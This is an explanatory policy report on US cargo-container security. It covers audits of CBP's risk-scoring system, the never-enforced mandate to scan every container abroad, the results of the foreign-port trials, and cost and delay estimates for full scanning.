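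The estimate is approximate because it rests on only 20 finds. Allowing for chance, the true positive rate in this example could be from about 3 to 8 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that most threats have low or medium scores, but too wide to detect a small improvement after a change in the rules.

CBP's existing random selection programme, the Compliance Measurement Program, could supply such a sample. It draws shipments from the customs entries that importers file, and GAO judged its sampling methods statistically valid. However, it cannot include containers for which nobody files an entry. The examinations must also be thorough enough to find a well-hidden threat, or the sample will understate how common smuggling is.

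Ports that examine every seventh container off a ship get a nearly random sample, provided the unloading order is unrelated to risk. CBP would need to record these examinations separately from those that officers choose themselves, because it couldn't tell from the mixed results what a random selection would have found.

Using the consulting firm's method, CBP calculated a "relative performance factor" in 2006, which measures how much better or worse ATS is than random selection at choosing containers. GAO described the factor but did not publish its value, which would show more directly than the two published rates whether the score is worth using.

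### How large the sample must be

A random sample that turns up nothing still puts a limit on how common smuggling can be. If a share *p* of all containers holds contraband, the chance that one random inspection finds none is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* inspections all find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

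For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 3,000 random inspections find nothing, the share of containers with contraband is probably below 0.1 percent. The table applies this rule to 12 million containers a year.

| Random inspections, all without a find | Upper bound on the share with contraband | Containers a year at that share |
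|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 120,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 120 |

Even if 300,000 inspections found no contraband, as many as 120 containers a year could still carry it. CBP imaged roughly 550,000 containers in fiscal 2011, so a sample of that size would have used more than half of that year's imaging. The rule also assumes that inspections find any contraband present. If officers miss half of it, the upper bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

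Random sampling works far better for common violations than for rare ones. In the Nigerian customs data that Kim and colleagues used, 3.83 percent of declarations were dishonest. At that rate, 3,000 random inspections would find about 115 dishonest declarations, enough to estimate the share to within about a fifth of its true value. The same precision would require more than 50,000 inspections for something found in 0.2 percent of shipments.

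If one container in a year's arrivals held a nuclear weapon, inspectors would need to sample 95 percent of all containers to have a 95 percent chance of including it. CBP can use sampling to measure how well ATS finds drugs or other contraband, but for nuclear weapons it must therefore rely on proxies, simulations and expert opinion.

### What the auditors found

Auditors have pressed CBP to test the score since 2004. ATS began as a tool for finding drugs, and CBP added terrorism rules in August 2002. Officials put the rules into use at once and expected to correct them later, an approach they called "implement and amend". This was understandable in the year after the September 2001 attacks, but correcting the rules required evidence about which ones worked.

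GAO found in 2004 that CBP had consulted few outside experts on the terrorism rules and had not put ATS through an adequate external review or test. CBP planned to compare ATS results with those of its random inspection programme, the Supply Chain Stratified Examination, but GAO found problems with the programme's methods. GAO recommended an external review, simulated attacks and random sampling that ports could not waive.

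Two years later, in March 2006, CBP had not finished any of these changes, according to GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006). It was still developing performance measures and a system for simulated tests, planning a comparison with random inspections, and acting on the findings of a 2005 peer review. It also had no comprehensive system for using the results of routine inspections to improve the rules.

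CBP had made more progress by August 2006, when GAO judged the consulting firm's measures good enough to provide a baseline but warned CBP to interpret the results cautiously. By May 2007 CBP had run about 26,000 mock shipments through ATS and changed some of the information in the system. Such tests can show whether the rules respond to the warning signs their designers had in mind, but not how often real smugglers display those signs.

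In March 2008 CBP added a module called the Cargo Enforcement Reporting and Tracking System to ATS, in which officers record what they find. CBP had previously been unable to compare random examinations with those that ATS had prompted, and the module removed an important obstacle to doing so. The comparison still depended on officers recording their results accurately.

In its 2010 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General found inconsistencies and possible errors in those records. CBP tested new rules on real shipping data but did not formally document the tests. The auditors also wanted more specific definitions of the risk categories that analysts used to sort examined cargo. Without clear definitions, two analysts could classify the same find differently and reach different conclusions about a rule.

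CBP focused on two of the five alternatives for its 2011 update because only those two used the new data from importers and carriers and reflected current threats from particular countries. During the 2012 audit, CBP could not show GAO any evidence that the version it chose was more accurate than the other one or the version it replaced.

CBP also did not monitor the new version once it was in use. Its plan called for quarterly assessments, but the agency did only one, in summer 2012, 18 months after the update, and divided the results into quarters. By then it had decided to hold a conference on the next update. It had also set no targets, so it had no agreed threshold at which poor results would require a change. Officials blamed a staff shortage after the consulting contract ended in July 2011.

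### How officers handled the high-risk shipments

In 2015, GAO found that CBP examined the vast majority of shipments that ATS scored as high-risk, but did not have accurate data on what had happened to all of them. The errors made CBP's performance look worse than it was, because on average 48 percent of the shipments its data listed as neither examined nor waived had not been high-risk arrivals.

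Some of these shipments never reached the United States because the carrier had deleted the bill of lading. Others had a low or medium score on arrival and became high risk only when the importer filed entry documents, after the cargo had left the port. An accuracy test must therefore use the score officers had when they made their decision.

GAO checked 40 shipments that CBP's data listed as neither examined nor waived, and found the label correct for only two. Officers had examined or waived 12 of the others, but either they had not recorded this properly or ATS had not linked the record to the shipment. The remaining 26 were not high-risk arrivals. GAO did not choose the 40 at random, so the proportions may not apply nationally. But any calculation of the score's accuracy leaves out examinations that are missing from the records.

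The auditors also found that ports applied different standards when they waived examinations. CBP policy listed several standard exceptions without defining them, and each targeting unit had developed its own definitions. One port might therefore examine a shipment that another would release, given the same score and information. These differences affect the accuracy figures because they change which shipments have a known outcome.

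Other audits that year found similar problems. Houston's seaport generally followed the targeting policy but needed to document its waivers better (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015). Officers examining rail cargo did not always use the mandatory ATS criteria or record their examination results (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015). Rail cargo is a different operation, but the finding shows that officers may not always use an agency's scoring system correctly.

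In response, CBP set criteria for the exceptions and began requiring supervisors to approve other waivers in the tracking system, both by the end of 2015. In May 2016 it added a report that lists high-risk shipments with no recorded examination or waiver, which port directors must monitor. GAO closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. GAO's *Maritime Security* (2016) reported that CBP and its parent department had made substantial progress on cargo security but that some challenges remained.

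### What has changed since the 2012 measurement

CBP agreed to both recommendations in the 2012 audit and expected to carry them out by September 2013. It completed the work in May 2015, when it revised its procedures for the maritime weight set. Managers must now compare any proposed weight set with the existing one before deciding whether to adopt it. The procedures also set a performance target and require CBP to review the weight set if it misses that target in two consecutive quarters.

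These rules address the main weaknesses that the auditors found in 2012. GAO's account of them does not disclose the target, describe the new performance measure or give any results, so it has no newer accuracy figure to compare with the 6.3 and 3.6 percent, which are for a version of the weight set introduced in early 2011. CBP may have improved the score considerably since then, but the change in procedures is not evidence that it has.

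In January 2025 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo works. That approach includes targeting, foreign port inspections, the trusted-trader programme and the Coast Guard's work. The audit was not designed to measure the accuracy of ATS, so its finding does not show how accurate the score is.

The problem was a lack of measurable goals. A 2015 government plan for transport security set out five maritime activities, none with a numerical target. By June 2024 the Coast Guard said it had completed three, but an agency can complete an activity such as assessing supply chain risks without learning whether dangerous cargo has become less likely to enter the country.

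GAO addressed both recommendations to the Coast Guard, which leads the maritime part of the plan. It asked the Coast Guard to work with its partners to set measurable goals and then use the results to judge the whole approach. The department agreed. Neither recommendation requires CBP to recalculate the accuracy of its risk score or publish the result.

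## Why was the US mandate to scan every container never carried out?

The Department of Homeland Security never enforced the mandate because the 2007 law lets the Secretary postpone the deadline by two years at a time. The Secretary did so in 2012, 2014 and 2016. In earlier trials, the department had scanned most US-bound containers at three small foreign ports but no more than 5 percent at two large ones. It concluded that full scanning was unrealistic. The mandate's defenders reply that the department never did the study that could have tested this conclusion.

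### From a trial to a deadline

Congress first ordered a trial. The SAFE Port Act of October 2006 required the Department of Homeland Security to choose three foreign ports with different features and trade volumes. Within a year, the department had to be scanning every US-bound container loaded at those ports.

The trial system had to combine imaging with radiation detection and send the results to US officials, who would use them to improve ATS. Six months after the system was running, the department had to give Congress a report that included an analysis of whether to expand it to other CSI ports. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title lists eight subjects for that analysis, including the infrastructure those ports would need, the cost of installing and maintaining the equipment, the effect on processing speed, and whether staff could use the images efficiently.

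The 2006 act also provided for full scanning later but set no date. The Secretary first had to determine that the system had a low enough false alarm rate, could work overseas and alongside existing equipment, would not significantly affect trade, and could alert officers automatically to high-risk cargo.

In August 2007, two months before the first trial began, Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act. The act required every container entering the country from July 1, 2012, to undergo both kinds of scan at a foreign port. CBP officials told GAO that the act changed the trials from a test of whether full scanning could work into the first stage of introducing it.

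The new act kept most of the 2006 requirements but reversed their effect. Under the old act, scanning could not start until the equipment met all of them. Under the new one, scanning would start on the deadline unless the Secretary certified to Congress that at least two of six conditions held. The U.S. Code gives these grounds for an extension:

- Scanning systems are not available to buy and install.
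- Their false alarm rate is too high for use in the supply chain.
- Ports overseas cannot buy, deploy or operate them, for example because of a port's physical characteristics.
- They do not integrate, where necessary, with existing systems.
- Using them would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo.
- They do not adequately alert staff, automatically, to questionable or high-risk cargo.

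Each extension lasts two years, and the law sets no limit on renewals. An extension can cover one port or many. It does not need congressional approval and takes effect 60 days after the Secretary reports to Congress on the traffic it covers, the evidence for it and what the department is doing to start scanning as early as possible.

The law did not specify who would scan the containers or who would pay. Its only penalty was to keep unscanned containers out of the country, which would have hurt American importers as well as foreign ports. Hong Kong alone shipped 9.2 percent of all US-bound containers in fiscal 2008, so refusing its unscanned cargo would have caused shortages in the United States long before Hong Kong could have installed enough scanners.

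### Trials at seven ports

CBP, the State Department and the Department of Energy announced the Secure Freight Initiative (SFI) in December 2006. They chose Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortes in Honduras and Southampton in the United Kingdom to satisfy the SAFE Port Act. CBP then sought out Hong Kong, Busan in South Korea, Salalah in Oman and Singapore, partly to test the equipment at larger ports where many containers move from one ship to another. The table shows the results GAO published in October 2009.

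| Port | Scanning began | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Share imaged | US government cost to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim | October 2007 | 29,191 | 86% | $7.6 million |
| Puerto Cortes | October 2007 | 188,438 | 78% | $5.4 million |
| Southampton | October 2007 | 20,687 | 56% | $14.2 million |
| Hong Kong | January 2008, ended April 2009 | 894,080 | 3% | $5.0 million |
| Busan | March 2009 | 720,582 | 5% | $13.0 million |
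| Salalah | Postponed | 55,053 | None | $18.5 million |
| Singapore | Withdrew before starting | Not given | None | $3.1 million |

The shares of containers checked for radiation were within two percentage points of the shares imaged. The figure for Busan covers only April and May 2009. The Department of Homeland Security spent another $30 million that it did not assign to any port. The most expensive port, Salalah, had not yet scanned any containers.

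At fiscal 2008 volumes, these shares would amount to about 247,000 imaged containers a year, or 13 percent of the containers the five active ports shipped to the United States. About three-fifths of them would come from Puerto Cortes. Even the best results fell short of what the law required. If CBP had enforced the mandate at these rates, it would have had to turn away about 4,000 containers a year from Qasim and 41,000 from Puerto Cortes.

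The low figures for Hong Kong and Busan, the two ports that mattered most, are also less informative than they look, because CBP had hardly tried full scanning there. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight, and truck drivers at both ports could decline to go through the imaging equipment. CBP officials said that most of the containers scanned were ones their officers had already flagged as high risk under CSI. The share scanned, 3 to 5 percent, was about what CBP achieved with ordinary targeting.

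### How the scanning worked

At the ports with working equipment, a truck carried its container through a radiation portal monitor and an imaging machine. This took three to five minutes on average. If the portal detected radiation, an officer used a handheld device to identify the source, which took another five to ten minutes.

CBP and the Energy Department put the image, the radiation readings and the ATS data on a single screen, which officers in the United States could also view. At the National Targeting Center in Virginia, GAO's auditors saw officers view scans from Qasim and watch the scanning through remotely controlled cameras. Officers in Newark, Baltimore and Savannah learned to use the scans from Southampton. In Honduras, customs officials found the images helped them look for drugs.

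However, the scans often came too early for officers to make full use of them. Trucks may deliver containers to a port well before the carrier has to file its manifest. Without the manifest, an officer cannot check the scan against the declared cargo and notice, for example, a dense block in a container listed as holding chairs. At the three working ports that GAO visited, officers were reviewing scans without any targeting information.

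Some images were also useless. At Hong Kong, GAO auditors saw trucks drive through the imaging machine too fast to produce a clear image. CBP officers at Long Beach showed them similar images from other SFI ports, including one that missed a third of the container. If CBP considered such a container a terrorism risk, officers would have to scan it again in the United States. The number of containers scanned is therefore higher than the number that officers could check using the images.

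Weather also caused problems. Rain at Southampton destroyed a piece of radiation equipment, and the port had reduced scanning capacity for two weeks while it waited for a replacement. Extreme heat caused breakdowns at Qasim. Better equipment could presumably solve these ordinary engineering problems, but it would have to work in every kind of climate, because more than 600 ports ship containers to the United States.

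### Containers that never pass a gate

Containers that move from one ship to another were much harder to scan. A container that arrives by truck has to pass through the port gate, where a scanner can image it. A transshipped container arrives by sea, waits in the yard and leaves on another ship. To scan it, the terminal operator would have to truck it to the scanner and back, sometimes with little time before the next ship sailed.

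Port officials told GAO that transshipped cargo made up about 50 percent of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah. At Southampton, British customs said it was impossible to send transshipped containers through the SFI equipment. The acting head of CBP testified in April 2009 that no proven technology could scan them.

The Energy Department thought this was too sweeping, because detecting radiation is easier than taking images. At Freeport in the Bahamas, it had mounted radiation panels on straddle carriers, the tall vehicles that lift and stack containers, and could check a high percentage of transshipped cargo. For Salalah, a government laboratory had developed mobile radiation detectors that could check containers as they came off a ship.

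In its comments on the audit, the Energy Department mentioned a compromise under which ports would image only transshipped containers that set off a radiation alarm. This would greatly reduce handling but would miss a well-shielded weapon.

Rail caused a similar problem on a smaller scale. Southampton's terminal operator at first paid about $60 per container to move rail cargo onto trucks and through the scanners. It stopped paying in April 2008, and the scanning of rail containers stopped too.

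Lack of space made all of this worse. In 2016 a company testing a new scanner in Boston said it could handle about 20 containers an hour, which was similar to other vehicle scanners on the market. Hong Kong's US-bound traffic in 2008 averaged about 100 containers an hour. Five scanners running day and night could have kept up if the containers had arrived evenly at one place. But they left from nine terminals and came in bursts, and half of them never passed through a gate, so each terminal would have needed its own scanners and room for trucks to queue.

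Officials at five of the seven ports also worried that radiation from the imaging equipment would harm drivers and port staff. CBP held meetings to explain the safety evidence, but Hong Kong and Busan still insisted that scanning be voluntary.

### Why foreign governments objected

At a foreign port, CBP depends on the host government, and on companies that can stop helping at any time. For about two months, the terminal operator at one port stopped telling CBP which containers were going to the United States, so officers had trouble working out which ones to image.

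Foreign governments had their own reasons to refuse. The British customs service lent 12 officers to the trial for six months, then withdrew them because it needed them for other work, such as finding drugs. Hong Kong assigned 18 officers, and a terminal operator there spent about $260,000 on a control room and computer systems. When the trial ended on schedule, Hong Kong and the United States agreed not to renew it. Hong Kong officials said they saw no benefit to the port's security, and that CBP's own statistics showed no trade benefit for scanned containers.

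Singapore dropped out before scanning began because it feared delays at one of the world's busiest ports. Oman postponed its trial over concerns about the scope, the timetable and what would count as success. South Korea agreed to a six-month trial and then to another six months. Officials in Asia and Europe generally told GAO that they had agreed only to a temporary trial.

They were also unwilling to pay for a programme that they thought protected only the United States. The US government paid most of the cost, although the Congressional Budget Office had assumed in 2007 that foreign ports would buy and maintain the equipment to keep trading with America.

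In May 2008 the European Parliament called for the United States to repeal the mandate. The next month, WCO members unanimously endorsed a resolution that warned of delays and congestion, with the United States abstaining. Foreign officials also argued that scanning every container was inconsistent with the WCO's security standards, under which customs services assess risk first. CBP had been a principal author of those standards, and the 2007 act directs the Secretary to act consistently with them.

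The European Commission said it might require scanning of American exports in return, although it doubted that scanning improved security. CBP would have found this difficult. Its officers could not easily tell where outbound containers were going, so a demand from a few countries might have forced them to scan all exports. As late as 2016, CBP had only ten imaging machines for Los Angeles and Long Beach together.

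Some American diplomats told GAO that they had trouble making progress on the unrelated issues of farm exports and chemical registration because foreign officials kept bringing up the dispute over container scanning.

The mandate also put existing inspections at risk. Officials in Singapore and South Korea said the United States could have CSI or SFI in their ports, but not both. After British customs officers left the Southampton trial, CBP staff found it harder to get suspicious containers opened. GAO cautioned that this might have happened because the British saw the trial as temporary. Still, a port that scanned every container but opened fewer suspicious ones could easily have been less secure than before.

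Scanning every container might also have made CBP's trusted-trader program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, less attractive. Three of the six companies that GAO interviewed said there would be less reason to belong if CBP scanned everyone's cargo. But all six generally expected to stay, and CBP did not think membership would decline.

### The study that CBP never did

CBP reported to Congress on the trials in June 2008. The agency concluded that full scanning was possible on a limited scale, where the host government cooperated, cargo volumes and transshipment were low, and the United States paid most of the costs. It did not expect to find those conditions at every port.

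In April 2009 the new Secretary, Janet Napolitano, considered options ranging from installing SFI at 70 ports, which shipped over 90 percent of US-bound containers, to asking Congress to repeal the mandate. She chose to scan all containers at a limited number of ports where CBP saw the greatest risk of nuclear smuggling. The department did not say whether this was a first step towards full scanning or a replacement for it.

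GAO found in October 2009 that CBP had not done the feasibility analysis of full scanning that the SAFE Port Act required. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security do the analysis, estimate the full cost, compare the costs and benefits with those of alternatives, and give Congress the results.

The department replied that it had already done most of this. It said that the trials were the feasibility analysis and that it had gone beyond the law by adding large ports. It agreed that a cost-benefit analysis would be useful but said that neither act required one, that the work would strain its resources, and that the Congressional Budget Office should do it.

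GAO rejected the claim about feasibility. The 2008 report had no analysis of the infrastructure other CSI ports would need or the cost of installing and maintaining the equipment there. The act required both analyses, and CBP acknowledged that it had done neither. GAO also thought CBP was better placed than the budget office to compare costs and benefits because CBP dealt with foreign customs services every day.

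The department was right that real trials can reveal problems that a desk study would miss. But trials at only five ports could not show how many of the other 600 were more like Puerto Cortes than Singapore. That was the most important thing to know, because Congress could have required scanning at the easier ports first.

CBP never did the work, and GAO closed all four recommendations as not implemented. According to GAO, CBP explained that SFI had shrunk from six ports to one and that there was no money for the analyses. The count of six suggests that Salalah did eventually start. CBP's explanation is rather circular, since the department itself had decided to cut the programme. SupplyChainBrain's *Federal Budget Likely to Torpedo Some U.S. Cargo Security Programs* (2010) reported that the department's budget request for fiscal 2011 would scale back SFI. An analysis of costs and benefits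 would have been most useful before that decision.

### The extensions of 2012, 2014 and 2016

The department had planned its first extension by 2009. CBP officials initially expected to justify it port by port and estimated that each site survey would take about two weeks. At that rate, one team would have needed more than 23 years to survey all 611 ports that shipped containers to the United States in fiscal 2008. In September 2009 department officials told GAO that the surveys were unnecessary because some of the conditions applied to every port.

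Competition between ports was another argument for a blanket extension. If one port bought scanners while a neighbour received an extension, shippers might move to the neighbour to avoid fees and delays. But an extension for everyone meant that a port gained nothing by investing early.

Napolitano signalled the decision well in advance, saying of the 2012 deadline, "We at this point are not going to insist on that," according to Security Magazine. Many in Congress had come to agree. Lawmakers wrote in the report accompanying the department's 2010 budget, quoted in FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, that full scanning was not feasible for the time being and would cost too much even if it were.

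Her formal letter to Congress is dated May 2, 2012, 60 days before the deadline. She wrote that scanning would significantly harm trade and that foreign ports did not have the space or layout to send containers through scanners efficiently. The department had changed its second ground since 2009, when officials planned to cite the lack of automatic alerts along with the effect on trade.

Many ports did lack space for scanners, but it isn't obvious that all of them did. Qasim and Puerto Cortes had room for scanners and had imaged most of their US-bound containers. A blanket extension covered them as well as Singapore.

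Jeh Johnson, Napolitano's successor, renewed the extension in 2014 on the same two grounds. In his letter, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*, he went further than she had and called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term. He also told his staff to make a better effort to meet the law's underlying aims by scanning more containers abroad, especially high-risk ones, and improving the ATS rules.

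Seventy business groups welcomed the decision. The American Association of Port Authorities (AAPA) signed their letter and met with the department that July to discuss alternatives to full scanning.

The department postponed the deadline for a third time in spring 2016. FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound* reported that CBP was then scanning 3.7 percent of about 11 million arriving containers. About 1 percent of the total was examined at foreign ports. The share that CBP imaged had barely changed in the nine years since Congress ordered full scanning.

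### The case for enforcing the mandate

The mandate's supporters in Congress were mostly House Democrats, who complained mainly that the department had never seriously tried to carry it out. In August 2010 Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, and two colleagues demanded a list of the obstacles at each port. SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010) reported that they also wanted a detailed schedule for carrying out the law by the end of September. The list would have supplied much of what the 2008 report lacked.

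Supporters of the mandate could point to an offer from the industry. In January 2009 four large terminal operators, including Hutchison Port Holdings and Dubai Ports World, formed a group to find ways to expand the Secure Freight Initiative. Where governments did not want to scan containers themselves, the companies proposed to buy and run the equipment and recover the cost through fees. They thought they could install scanners at their terminals in about 18 months. The United States would supply staff to read the images, pay for scanning at ports with too little traffic to cover the cost, and handle closer inspections. The plan did not cover transshipped containers.

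CBP rejected the plan. Officials said that terminal operators make money by moving containers quickly and might not review the scans properly. This concern was fair for radiation alarms, which the companies would have resolved with local officials, but less so for images, which US staff would have read. CBP also objected that the plan included ports that were not on its high-risk list, though this was an advantage for anyone who wanted every container scanned.

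At a hearing in July 2016, Representative Janice Hahn, whose California district included port areas, argued instead that good enough technology already existed. She also said companies were unlikely to develop better scanners while the department kept dismissing the idea. If she was right, the extensions helped prolong the conditions that justified them. Two years earlier, she had introduced a bill to pay for advanced scanners at two ports, to show that full scanning could work.

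Todd Owen, a senior CBP official, answered that he had never seen an X-ray machine that could detect anomalies automatically. He said an operator still had to study every image, and the delay would spread along the supply chain. Hahn replied that he did not believe this.

Both may have been partly right. The Boston scanner was supposed to find nuclear material automatically, even behind shielding. Its developer, who had a contract with the department, admitted that 20 containers an hour was too slow for full scanning. But he said it could go four or five times faster if automated vehicles brought the containers, and faster still if it looked only for nuclear material. Representative Duncan Hunter, a Republican subcommittee chairman, also wanted the department to concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, because he feared it would spend a decade on a perfect machine that could also find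 cocaine.

The debate over cost was more confused. In 2012 Security Magazine reported estimates from $200 million to at least $16 billion, while Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning In Billions* gave a later Congressional Budget Office estimate of $12 billion to $32 billion over a decade. In 2014 Senator Tom Coburn said that $16 billion did not seem much compared with the $1 trillion that an attack on a large port might cost. But whether scanning was worth the price depended on how much less likely it would make such an attack, and nobody in the debate had a good estimate of that.

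Coburn accepted that full scanning might not be viable but thought that scanning 2 to 4 percent was too little. He also complained that the government had spent $2.1 billion on cargo programmes to meet a requirement it would never fulfil. Most of that money must have gone to programmes other than SFI, which had cost about $97 million by June 2009.

He then pointed out that overseas scanning cannot detect contraband put into a container after it has left port. CBP's Kevin McAleenan replied that drug smugglers do break container seals and leave loads just inside the doors. On a ship at sea, they can usually reach only the containers around the deck. CBP uses the stow plan to identify those containers and checks seals on arrival. A clean scan in Honduras is good evidence only of what the container held at the time, so CBP would still need some checks in the United States.

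### Where the mandate stands

Neither side has managed to change the law. Before the first extension, one bill would have delayed the deadline by three years and required only one of the two kinds of scan. Another would have dropped the mandate if the department certified that its existing programmes were adequate. In June 2016, more than 100 trade associations urged the administration to ask Congress for repeal. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §982* shows that the mandate was still in the Code in the 119th Congress, which began in 2025.

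Congress has instead passed narrower laws. In October 2018 it told the department to request proposals for better scanning technology within a year, and at least every five years after that. The department must judge the proposals by their false positives, delays and effect on the supply chain, and it may test the equipment at up to four ports. The 2018 law covers ports in the United States, so it cannot satisfy the requirement to scan containers before they leave foreign ports. The *Securing America's Ports Act* (2021) required a plan for scanning all vehicles and freight trains at land borders.

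It is unclear whether the department has kept renewing the extension. No official record of a renewal in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 or 2026 is readily available. This is weak evidence that the renewals stopped, because the law requires the Secretary to report to Congress but not to publish the report. The 2012 letter became public after a trade magazine obtained a copy. If the department let the 2016 extension lapse, the millions of unscanned containers that CBP has admitted each year since July 2018 entered illegally. If it renewed on schedule, the current extension runs until July 2028.

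Full scanning continues on a very small scale. In 2016, Pakistani customs and local staff were still scanning all containerized cargo that left Qasim, using equipment donated by the United States. Officers in Virginia read the results and watched by live video. About 65,000 containers came to the United States through the port in 2015. CBP started a similar operation at Aqaba in Jordan in July 2016. The agency said such scanning made sense only where the threat was extremely high, traffic was low, space was set aside for it, and the local government supported it to protect its trade with the United States.

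According to GAO, only one SFI port was left by September 2022, and the National Targeting Center ran it remotely. GAO did not name the port, but the center listed both Qasim and Aqaba among the ports it covered from the United States. The other SFI ports had gone back to examining only the containers that CBP selected.

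## What would it cost to scan every container?

In June 2016, CBO estimated that scanning every US-bound container at a foreign port would cost $12 billion to $32 billion over ten years. Imaging every container on arrival in the United States would add only $4 billion to $8 billion to what CBP already spends. These figures cover setting up and running the system. The cost of delays is much harder to estimate and depends largely on whether a person has to read every image.

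### What drives the 2016 estimate

CBO started from about 12 million containers a year and assumed traffic would grow 2.5 percent annually. It expected CBP's current practice of imaging about 5 percent of containers to cost $1.3 billion over ten years, in 2015 dollars, and compared that with five ways of expanding that practice.

| What CBP or its partners would do | Ports | Cost over ten years |
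|---|---|---|
| Scan and image all containers at every foreign port that loads them | 453 | $22–32 billion |
| Scan and image all containers at the busiest foreign ports | 121 | $12–22 billion |
| Image all containers at US ports | 74 | $4–8 billion more than now |
| Image all containers at the busiest US ports | 32 | $4–7 billion more than now |
| Image about 10 percent of containers at US ports | | $1–2 billion more than now |

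The range of $12 billion to $32 billion covers both overseas plans. For each plan, the higher figure is the estimated cost if CBP keeps its current equipment and procedures. The lower figure is the estimated cost with faster procedures, or with new technology that CBP could introduce within several years.

Some accounts give $22 billion as the lower end because they describe only the plan for all 453 ports. For example, *Cargo screening costs could skyrocket*, a news summary of the study, gives a range of $22 billion to $32 billion. But $22 billion is also the upper end for the 121 busiest ports, so the figure is ambiguous unless the writer says which plan it belongs to.

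The number of ports equipped greatly affects the total cost because most ports send very little to the United States. The 121 busiest load 97 percent of US-bound containers. The other 332 together load about 360,000 a year, or roughly three per port per day, and equipping them adds about $10 billion. CBO's costs per container imply a total of about 147 million containers over the ten years, of which the smaller ports would load some 4.4 million. The added cost is therefore nearly $2,300 for each of those containers, compared with $80 to $150 at the busy ports. Under the cheaper plan, which equips only the busy ports, shippers would have to send these containers through one of them. They would presumably pay for the detour themselves, and the small ports would lose the business.

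US ports are cheaper to equip for much the same reason. The average US port on CBO's list receives about 440 containers a day, while the average foreign port loads about 73 a day for the United States. CBP also already has radiation portals and some imaging machines at US ports. Including CBP's current spending, imaging every container there would cost about $36 to $63 per container, compared with the roughly $180 CBP now spends on each container it images. But imaging containers at US ports would not satisfy the 2007 mandate.

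If the US government paid for scanning at all 453 foreign ports, CBP's total budget would have to rise by 17 to 25 percent, unless the agency cut other work. The government could instead charge shippers an average fee of $150 to $220 per container. According to Defense Daily, the Bush and Obama administrations resisted the mandate partly because they expected the United States to pay a large share of the cost.

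### Exports, and countries that refuse

The headline range excludes the cost of scanning American exports, which other governments might demand in return. CBO estimated separately that scanning exports would raise the total for all foreign ports to between $37 billion and $63 billion, and the total for the busiest ports to between $27 billion and $53 billion.

The difference, $15 billion to $31 billion, is about four times what CBO expected imaging every import at US ports to cost. One likely reason is that CBP does not routinely scan outbound containers, so it would have less to build on. The American government or American exporters would presumably have to pay for this, even if foreign ports paid to scan containers bound for the United States.

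CBO did not examine whether foreign governments and terminal operators would agree to take part. The full plan could need the consent of more than 100 countries and hundreds of port operators. The trials had shown that this consent was hard to get and keep, so the estimate is best read as the cost of the system if everyone agreed to it.

Later CBO estimates on scanning cover land crossings. CBO (2020) expected that, with steady funding, CBP would be scanning every vehicle at the southern border near the end of the decade and at the northern border sometime after 2030. CBO (2023) assessed a Senate bill that would have CBP scan 90 percent of commercial vehicles entering the country by the end of fiscal 2026. It named construction, equipment, maintenance and staff as the main costs, and the layout of the crossings as a significant uncertainty. Layout is presumably a bigger problem at foreign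 ports, because the US government does not control them as it does its border crossings.

### What Europe expected to pay

The European Commission's *Secure trade and 100% scanning of containers* (2010) estimates the mandate's cost for European ports, drawing on three studies of its effects on customs, transport and trade. European ports that ship to the United States would have to invest about €430 million by 2020 in scanners, buildings and handling equipment. They would also need about 2,200 extra staff, and their annual running costs would rise by about €225 million.

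A large North Sea port would have to spend over €50 million on scanning and radiation detection alone. A small port might need only about €5 million, but the Commission thought that ports sending fewer than 50,000 containers a year to the United States might not find the investment worthwhile and could lose that trade altogether.

The Commission expected moving containers to the scanners to raise direct transport costs by about 10 percent per consignment. At 2007 volumes, that would have added €243 million to €440 million a year, on top of the cost of scanning. For containers that arrive by rail or barge, the extra handling would cost €50 to €70 each. An EU official had given a preliminary figure of $300 for moving a stacked container to a checkpoint, according to FreightWaves' *EU offers harsh indictment of box scan law*. About 47 percent of Rotterdam's US-bound containers arrived by ship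 or barge, so the difference between those figures would greatly affect costs there.

Neither customs authorities nor terminal operators in Europe were willing to absorb these costs. Operators said they would do the extra handling if they could charge for it. Shippers would then pay the charges and pass them on to American importers and consumers.

The European Commission also estimated the wider economic loss at close to €10 billion for the EU and the United States together, and at about €17 billion a year worldwide. If every country copied the American rule, the worldwide loss might reach €150 billion a year. These estimates call for more caution than the port figures. The €10 billion comes from a model of how higher costs spread through the two economies, and it is some 15 to 20 times the direct cost to Europe of running the scanners and moving the containers, which is roughly €500 million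 to €700 million a year. The Commission was also a party to the dispute and had argued against the mandate since 2008.

### Why a busy scanner causes long delays

The Commission expected containers to spend two or three extra days in port. A scan takes minutes, so most of that delay would be time spent waiting.

Suppose one scanner takes 20 minutes per container on average, and some containers take much longer than others. If containers arrive at random but at a steady average rate, a standard formula gives the average wait:

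wait = scanning time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the time that the scanner is busy.

| Share of time the scanner is busy | Average wait before a scan |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 70% | 47 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours |

Raising a scanner's load from 50 to 70 percent of its capacity adds less than half an hour to the average wait, but raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds more than a day. A scanner that is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog, so each slow inspection delays every container behind it. At 100 percent, the queue grows without limit. A port can keep waits short only by buying enough scanners that each is idle for much of the day, which makes each scan more expensive.

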